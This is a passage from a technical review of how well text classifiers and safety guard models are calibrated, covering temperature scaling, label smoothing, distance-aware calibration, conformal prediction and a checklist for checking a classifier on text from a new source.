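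Context can also influence a guard's verdict when it shouldn't. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe replies to safe messages and then to unsafe ones. The share of replies judged unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and by 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It didn't change for ShieldGemma, which uses separate prompts for messages and replies.

Neither study reports how well confidence separates a guard's errors from its correct decisions. Lek and colleagues report an AUPRC, but only for separating unsafe text from safe text. *CorrectGuard* (2026) comes closer by training separate models to predict whether a guard's decision is right. On datasets left out of training, these models' AUROC stayed high, but their best ECE was 20.6 points. An operator could therefore use their predictions to choose which decisions to review first, but not as probabilities of error.

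Writing out the reasoning before the verdict can also make a guard's scores less useful. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard for images and text that gave only a label had an ECE of 4.3 points. For the reasoning version, 99.8% of the scores were practically 0 or 1, which leaves an operator who wants fewer false alarms almost no room to adjust the threshold. The written reasoning probably settles the verdict before the guard gives its label, so the probability of the label word shows only that the verdict follows from the reasoning.

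### Comparisons with fine-tuned encoders

*MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) compares encoders and generative models on reports of problems with medical devices. Each report has an average of about nine correct labels out of 1,154 possible labels. The fine-tuned models were trained on about 299,000 reports, while each question to the prompted models included ten similar reports. The test set contains 10,288 later reports.

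They measure error ranking with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). Like the normalised AURC, it gives the share of the possible improvement over a random order that the ranking achieves, but it scores each answer by its overlap with the correct set of labels.

| Model | How it classifies | Macro-F1 | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin-1B encoder | Classification head | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Classification head | 0.54 | 0.47 |
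| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned to write labels | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Prompted | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Prompted | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Prompted, with reasoning | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | Prompted, with reasoning | 0.54 | Not measured |

The encoder with a classification head did almost as well as a generative model eight times its size. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to write the labels made it less accurate but better at ranking its errors. The PRR comparison slightly favours the models that write labels, because Agarwal and colleagues report the best of several token-based scores for each such model. The prompted Llama-3.1-70B also ranked its answers well, but those answers were much less accurate.

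Reasoning improved Qwen3's labels, especially the rare ones, but made its confidence less useful. The median PRR was 0.21 for reasoning models and 0.49 for other prompted models. Saturated scores, which appeared in the reasoning guard, may be one cause, though Agarwal and colleagues do not settle the question.

In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, stated confidence was useless for ranking, with a PRR of 0.00 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.01 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Repeated sampling achieved 0.57 and 0.51, far better than Cook and Song's results would suggest. This may be because Agarwal and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, and because a set of nine labels can vary in more ways than a single label.

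*MADE* provides less evidence on calibration. It computes ECE only on labels that apply and interprets values of 0.45 to 0.97 as underconfidence, but a calibrated classifier can also have a high ECE when it is computed this way. For example, if a classifier gives a label a probability of 0.10 on a group of reports and 10% of them have that label, it is calibrated, but its probability is 0.90 too low on the reports that have the label.

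*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test of calibration. It compares fine-tuned classifiers with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on 5,000 news articles with 103 possible topics. Its version of the ECE gives equal weight to cases where a classifier assigns a label and cases where it does not, so errors are not averaged away by the many topics that obviously don't apply. The fine-tuned models had higher F1, and the BERT-based ones were the best calibrated, even though the generative models received similar labelled articles in the prompt. Without those articles, the generative models' macro-F1 was typically about 20 points lower. The study does not measure error ranking.

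The encoders' advantage in both comparisons depends on having plenty of labelled training data and varies by task. *TypedBench* (2026) cites a study in which a fine-tuned RoBERTa beat prompted models by 11.8 points on one dataset of user requests and tied with them on another.

The results also apply only to the models tested. GPT-5, the newest model in *MADE*, matched the best fine-tuned classifier in macro-F1, but its interface doesn't provide the token probabilities that the uncertainty scores require. Cook and Song tested newer open models but no fine-tuned encoders, so their results can't show whether the gap in calibration or error ranking has closed.

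## How to repair confidence, and how far the repair carries over

Overconfidence on familiar text is easy to correct. Adjusting a classifier's confidence scores with a single number, fitted on a few hundred labelled examples, usually removes most of it. The correction is reliable only for text like those examples, so a classifier used on text from a new source needs a new correction, and sometimes retraining.

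### Temperature scaling step by step

The standard repair, temperature scaling, has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled texts that played no part in training.
2. Run the classifier on them and save the logits.
3. Find the number T, called the temperature, for which softmax(z/T) has the lowest log loss on these texts.
4. Divide the logits of every later text by T before applying the softmax.

If a two-label classifier's logits differ by 4, its confidence is 0.982. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 halves the difference and lowers the confidence to 0.881. Temperature scaling never changes the chosen label and, with two labels, it doesn't change how predictions rank by likelihood of error either.

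Suppose the gap is 4 on each of 100 held-out sentences and the classifier gets 88 of them right. The log loss is 0.498 without scaling, 0.367 at T = 2 and 0.433 at T = 4. The loss is lowest at almost exactly T = 2, where the confidence matches the accuracy of 88%.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a simple search will find the minimum. A unique best temperature exists if the held-out set contains at least one error. Without any errors, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes the classifier's confidence towards 100% on every text. A small set can easily contain no errors, since a classifier with 95% accuracy gets 50 texts in a row right about 8% of the time. One safeguard is to keep T at 1 or above.

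Temperature scaling also works without logits. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same probabilities as dividing the logits by T, so a developer can apply the method to a web service that returns only probabilities.

Temperature scaling usually improves calibration on familiar text. When Guo and colleagues tested it on small text networks that predate BERT, it lowered the ECE from 8.0 to 4.1 points on newsgroup posts and from 6.6 to 1.8 on film reviews, but did not help on Reuters news, where the ECE was already below 1. For BERT, Desai and Durrett report a drop from about 2.5 points to about 1 on all three of their tasks.

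More flexible corrections can do worse. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a table of fitted weights and adds a constant for each label, raised the ECE on the newsgroup posts to 9.1 points. It can also change which label the classifier chooses. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the chosen label.

### Why a temperature fitted on one source is wrong for another

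The best temperature depends on the size of the logits and on how often the classifier is right, and both can change with the source. Suppose the classifier above still has a logit gap of 4 on a new source but gets only 70% of the sentences right. The best temperature is then 4/ln(0.70/0.30) = 4.7. The old temperature of 2 gives a confidence of 0.881, which is 18 percentage points too high.

Desai and Durrett's results for BERT show the same problem. The ECE columns are for the unfamiliar text, in percentage points.

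| Familiar → unfamiliar text | Best temperature, familiar | Best temperature, unfamiliar | ECE without scaling | ECE with the familiar temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | 1.20 | 1.41 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Quora → Twitter | 1.34 | 2.91 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | 0.99 | 3.61 | 12.6 | 12.8 |

The old temperature helped where the two best temperatures were close and was useless where they were far apart.

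Spelling mistakes are enough to cause this. In *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT to recognize six emotions in tweets, then altered the test tweets with a program that makes small changes such as swapping neighbouring letters ("take" becomes "tkae").

| Proportion of noise | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
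|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.1% | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 83.5% | 0.099 | 0.096 |
| 20% | 67.8% | 0.220 | 0.215 |
| 30% | 51.6% | 0.291 | 0.284 |
| 50% | 31.2% | 0.301 | 0.292 |

BERT was already well calibrated on the clean tweets, so there was almost nothing to correct. Its fitted temperature in the paper's main experiment was 1.03, where 1 would leave its confidence unchanged. Good calibration on familiar text therefore does not ensure good calibration on damaged text.

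The alternatives differ mainly in the data they need.

| Remedy | Data needed beyond the training set | Can it change the error ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, regularised fine-tuning | None, but the developer must retrain | Yes |
| Shift-adjusted temperature | Unlabelled text from the new source | Not with two labels |
| Distance-aware calibration | Labelled familiar text and unlabelled text from any other source | Yes |
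| New temperature | Labelled text from the new source | Not with two labels |
| Further fine-tuning | Labelled text from the new source | Yes |

### Remedies during training

With three labels, label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 sets the training target to 0.90 for the recorded label and 0.05 for each of the others. The loss on a text is then lowest when the recorded label's logit is ln(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.9 above each of the others, so longer training no longer widens this gap without limit.

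With two labels, smoothing at this rate changes the average target in the same way as flipping 10% of the training labels at random. A classifier that would otherwise learn a probability of 0.98 learns 0.884. This should make it underconfident on familiar text, and Desai and Durrett's results fit that expectation. The table gives the ECE in points, without and with smoothing.

| Test data | BERT | RoBERTa |
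|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 2.5 → 7.1 | 1.9 → 6.4 |
| Quora (familiar) | 2.7 → 6.3 | 2.3 → 6.1 |
| SWAG (familiar) | 2.5 → 10.0 | 1.8 → 8.8 |
| MNLI (unfamiliar) | 7.0 → 3.7 | 3.6 → 4.5 |
| Twitter (unfamiliar) | 8.5 → 6.3 | 9.6 → 8.9 |
| HellaSWAG (unfamiliar) | 12.6 → 5.7 | 11.9 → 2.1 |

Smoothing made calibration worse on all the familiar text and better in five of the six tests on unfamiliar text. It lowers confidence whether or not the text is unusual, so it works best when the shift causes about as much overconfidence as the smoothing removes, and a developer can't know in advance whether it will.

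Kong and colleagues designed a form of fine-tuning that treats familiar and unusual inputs differently. For each training text, the program creates two artificial ones by changing the numbers that represent its tokens:

- It moves one slightly towards another training text and mixes their labels in a ratio of 90 to 10. This discourages sudden jumps in confidence between similar texts.
- It pushes the other further away, in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and penalizes any confident answer. This stands in for unfamiliar text.

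On posts from 20 newsgroups, the ECE was 11.6 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 8.2 with temperature scaling, 6.2 with label smoothing and 4.4 with this method. On questions from Yahoo, a simpler penalty on confident answers did slightly better (3.0 compared with 3.4).

The method is sensitive to how far the program moves the second kind of artificial text from the training data. If it moves the text too little, the text still resembles the training data and the classifier becomes underconfident. The second kind isn't always needed for calibration on familiar text. With 15 of the newsgroups, using only the first kind gave an ECE of 2.8 points, compared with 3.7 for both, although the researchers had to adjust the settings for the first kind.

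Kong and colleagues also report better error detection, but their measure depends on the confidence values as well as their order. It averages F1 over confidence thresholds up to 0.5, so lowering every confidence can improve it. Temperature scaling alone raised the score from 2.3 to 6.1 on the 15 newsgroups, and the new method raised it to 9.1. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from better ranking. Their unfamiliar texts fit none of the labels, so the study provides no evidence on calibration when the task stays the same and the source changes.

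### What unlabelled text can fix

No method can guarantee calibration on a new source from unlabelled text alone. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this with a simple case. Suppose every new text looks the same to the classifier, and its answer is right 25% of the time in one possible world and 75% in another. The unlabelled texts are identical in both worlds, so any method must return the same confidence in both, and that confidence will be wrong by at least 25 points in one of them. Methods that use unlabelled text therefore depend on an assumption about how the new source differs.

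Zhang and colleagues assume that a classifier's entropy rises as its accuracy falls. Their shift-adjusted temperature is

T_new = (1 + s) × T_old,

where s is the average relative increase in entropy from clean to noisy text. If entropy rises by 150%, a temperature of 1.03 becomes 2.6. Averaged over three tasks, two models and four kinds of noise, the ECE was 14.9 points without correction, 11.7 with ordinary temperature scaling and 4.6 with the adjusted temperature.

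At the lowest noise level on the emotion task, the adjustment did no better than an existing method that combines three temperatures. It would also fail where it matters most, when a classifier stays confident on unfamiliar text, because the entropy hardly rises and so the temperature hardly changes. The experiments compared each noisy text with its clean original. A developer with text from a new source doesn't have those originals, but comparing the average entropy of two collections might work instead.

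Distance-aware calibration adjusts each text separately. Gasparin and Detommaso (2024), in *Distance-aware Calibration for Pre-trained Language Models*, measure the distance d from a new text's vector to its nearest neighbours in the training set, then mix the classifier's probabilities with a uniform guess:

new p_k = e^(−φd) p_k + (1 − e^(−φd))/K.

The fitted number φ controls how fast confidence falls with distance. With two labels and an original confidence of 0.982, a nearby text with e^(−φd) = 0.9 ends up at 0.93, and a distant one with e^(−φd) = 0.3 at 0.64. The two texts had the same confidence before, so this correction can change the error ranking. (Density-aware calibration, a related method for images, also makes the classifier less certain far from the training data.)

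The developer chooses φ by balancing the ECE on labelled familiar text against how well confidence separates familiar text from some unlabelled collection, which need not come from the new source. The table gives the ECE on unfamiliar text, in points.

| Task and model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Distance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, BERT | 11.3 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Paraphrases, RoBERTa | 12.4 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
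| Inference, BERT | 13.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 11.6 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Ordinary temperature scaling did better in the last case, and it also did better on familiar text in three of the four cases. For a classifier of film reviews, the distance-aware method did worst when the unlabelled collection was also film reviews, perhaps because those reviews were too similar to the training data. The method can only lower confidence, so it cannot correct underconfidence. It also requires the operator to store vectors for the whole training set.

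Two older approaches reuse labelled data from the original source. Importance weighting gives more weight to old texts that resemble the new ones. Class-balance correction uses the classifier's outputs to estimate each label's share of the new texts, then adjusts the predicted odds to match. Afrin and Shihab tested both on language models used to judge whether another model's answers were right, across eight tasks including mathematics and summarization.

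Each approach worked on artificial data that satisfied its assumption. On the real tasks, importance weighting made no difference because, for any pair of tasks, no text from the old task resembled those from the new one. Class-balance correction made the Brier score worse in 49% of the transfers, so developers should use it only when they have good reason to believe that nothing except the class balance has changed.

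### Refitting on a small labelled sample

A few hundred labels from the new source can repair even severe miscalibration. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four encoders to sort posts into normal, depression, anxiety and stress. They refitted the temperature on 625 labelled Reddit comments or 286 labelled tweets and tested on the rest. The average ECE fell from 0.364 to 0.044. The fitted temperatures were between 3.1 and 9.5.

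The classifiers were still only 41% to 47% accurate on the tweets. Changing the temperature cannot improve that accuracy; it can only lower the classifiers' confidence to match it.

Fine-tuning on the same labelled posts raised the classification AUC by 0.22 on average, but its ECE was higher than with temperature scaling in seven of the eight comparisons, with values up to 0.099. The two methods could be combined, using separate labels for each, but Pall and Yadav did not test this. They ran the fine-tuning only once per case. The new test sets used emotion labels in place of mental health categories, counting anger as stress, for example, so some of the AUC gain may come from learning a different labelling rule.

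Even 16 labels can help if the original confidence is bad enough. In Afrin and Shihab's main experiment, a temperature fitted on 16 examples from the new task lowered the Brier score by 0.171 on average but made it worse in 9% of transfers. A temperature fitted on a single other task lowered the score by 0.147 and made it worse in 13%. Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, made the score worse in 34% of transfers when fitted on another task.

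But the average Brier score before any correction was 0.414, so the 16 labels lowered it to about 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 that answering 0.5 every time would give. The repair mostly replaced extreme, unreliable probabilities with values near 0.5, so this is weak evidence that 16 labels would improve a text classifier that is only moderately overconfident.

Refitting also requires trustworthy labels, since a temperature fitted on noisy ones can make a calibrated classifier underconfident.

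### Setting an abstention threshold

To set a threshold, the developer sorts a set of labelled texts, for example 500, by confidence and finds the lowest threshold at which no more than, say, 5% of accepted predictions are wrong.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Error rate | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

The lower threshold meets the 5% limit in this sample, but the true error rate could well be above it, while the higher threshold leaves a margin. Trying many thresholds on the same texts makes the best one look better than it is, so the developer should confirm the choice on other labelled texts.

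The expected error rate holds only if predictions above the threshold are right as often on the new texts as on the labelled ones. Suppose a fifth of the accepted texts from a new source are of an unfamiliar kind, and the classifier gets only 75% of those right. If the rest keep the original 2% error rate, the error rate among accepted predictions becomes 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 25% = 6.6%, more than three times the original. The share of texts accepted might not change, so the operator would see no warning.

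A new temperature also requires a new threshold. With two labels and T = 2, an old confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81. If the operator keeps the threshold at 0.95, the classifier will abstain far more often. Afrin and Shihab found this problem with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks cut the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37%. Each abstention cost 0.5, and the average cost of decisions rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

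### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct label. In the most common version, the developer gives each of n labelled texts a score, such as one minus the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. For a permitted miss rate α, the cutoff is the score at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ in ascending order. The set for a new text contains every label whose score is at or below the cutoff.

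With 200 labelled texts and α = 0.10, the cutoff is the 181st smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. The sentence about ratification has probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, so it gets only the label "complex". A sentence with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 gets both labels, which amounts to abstaining.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the labelled texts and the new one is equally likely. The new text's score is then equally likely to take any of the 201 positions, so the chance that it falls among the lowest 181 is at least 181/201, or 90%. A bad classifier has the same guarantee, though its sets will be larger. The guarantee is lost if the labelled texts are from textbooks and the new ones are from news.

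Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all texts. If half the texts get both labels, those sets always contain the correct label, so a 10% miss rate overall means that 20% of the single-label answers are wrong. The misses can also concentrate on unfamiliar text, since a classifier could reach 90% coverage by covering the 90% of texts that resemble its training data and missing all the others.

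Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, try to spread the coverage more evenly. Their method splits labelled data from the new source into two parts. It uses the first part to train an audit model, which predicts whether the original classifier is right from the input, the classifier's confidence and, if available, the input's distance from the training data. When there are only two labels, the method uses the audit model's estimate as the probability of the label the classifier chose. It uses the second part to set the conformal cutoff. Another version sets a higher cutoff for inputs where the audit model predicts more errors, so their prediction sets include more labels.

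The tests used artificial data and images, including tissue scans for detecting tumours, with between 200 and 5,000 labelled examples. In the tumour test, 90% of the scans came from the original hospital and 10% from another. Standard conformal prediction and the audited versions all reached about 90% coverage overall, but the standard method fell below that on inputs that the classifier often got wrong. The audited versions covered those inputs better without making the prediction sets much larger. Retraining the classifier on the same data gave unnecessarily large sets.

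"Unknown shift" means the method can be used without knowing what has changed. It still needs labels from the new source, and any later change breaks exchangeability again. With few labels, the audit model can be too weak to help. Zhou and colleagues did not test the method on text, where labelling rules can change along with the inputs.

### How many labels a check needs

If a classifier gets 80% of n randomly chosen texts right, the 95% interval for its accuracy is about ±1.96 √(0.8 × 0.2/n).

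| Labelled texts | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points |
| 1,500 | ±2.0 points |

With 200 labels, the true accuracy is probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. If average confidence is 95%, the classifier is clearly overconfident. If it is 83%, 200 labels are too few to tell whether the classifier is overconfident. The temperature is therefore uncertain too. For a constant logit gap of 4, this accuracy range corresponds to temperatures between 2.3 and 3.7.

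Error ranking is harder to measure. With 40 errors among 200 predictions, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.84, which is narrow enough to tell a good score from a useless one but too wide to choose between two good ones.

Formal guarantees require many more labels. Afrin and Shihab derived a test that certifies when an old correction must fail on a new task. The test covers several measured averages at once and assumes nothing about their distributions, so it would need 1,266 labels per task to reduce the margin of error on each average to 5 points. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it detected only 13% of the harmful transfers. Afrin and Shihab conclude that a team with few labels should use them to fit a new temperature.

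### A checklist for new text

1. **Define a correct answer.** Write down the labelling rule for the new source, and decide whether confidence should match majority labels or the split among annotators. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) treats a change in how people label as a shift in its own right, separate from a change in the texts.
2. **Label a random sample.** Use at least 200 texts for a first check and 500 or more to set a threshold. Do not pick only the uncertain ones, since that hides confident mistakes.
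3. **Run the classifier unchanged.** Compare its accuracy with its average confidence, overall and for each predicted label.
4. **Decide whether it is accurate enough.** If not, collect more labels and fine-tune it, because no temperature will add accuracy.
5. **Check the ranking.** Count how many errors fall among the least confident 10% or 20% of predictions. If there are hardly more than chance would put there, try averaged dropout or a distance score before relying on abstention.
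6. **Refit the temperature.** Fit it on part of the sample and keep it only if it lowers the log loss on the rest.
7. **Set the threshold last.** Use the rescaled confidence, and require the upper limit of the error rate, not just the estimate, to be acceptable.
8. **Confirm the result on fresh labels.** These texts should have played no part in any earlier step.
9. **Keep checking accepted predictions.** Label a random sample of them regularly, since nobody reviews them otherwise. Even if 100 in a row are right, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. When the source, the labelling rule or the classifier changes, start again from the first step.
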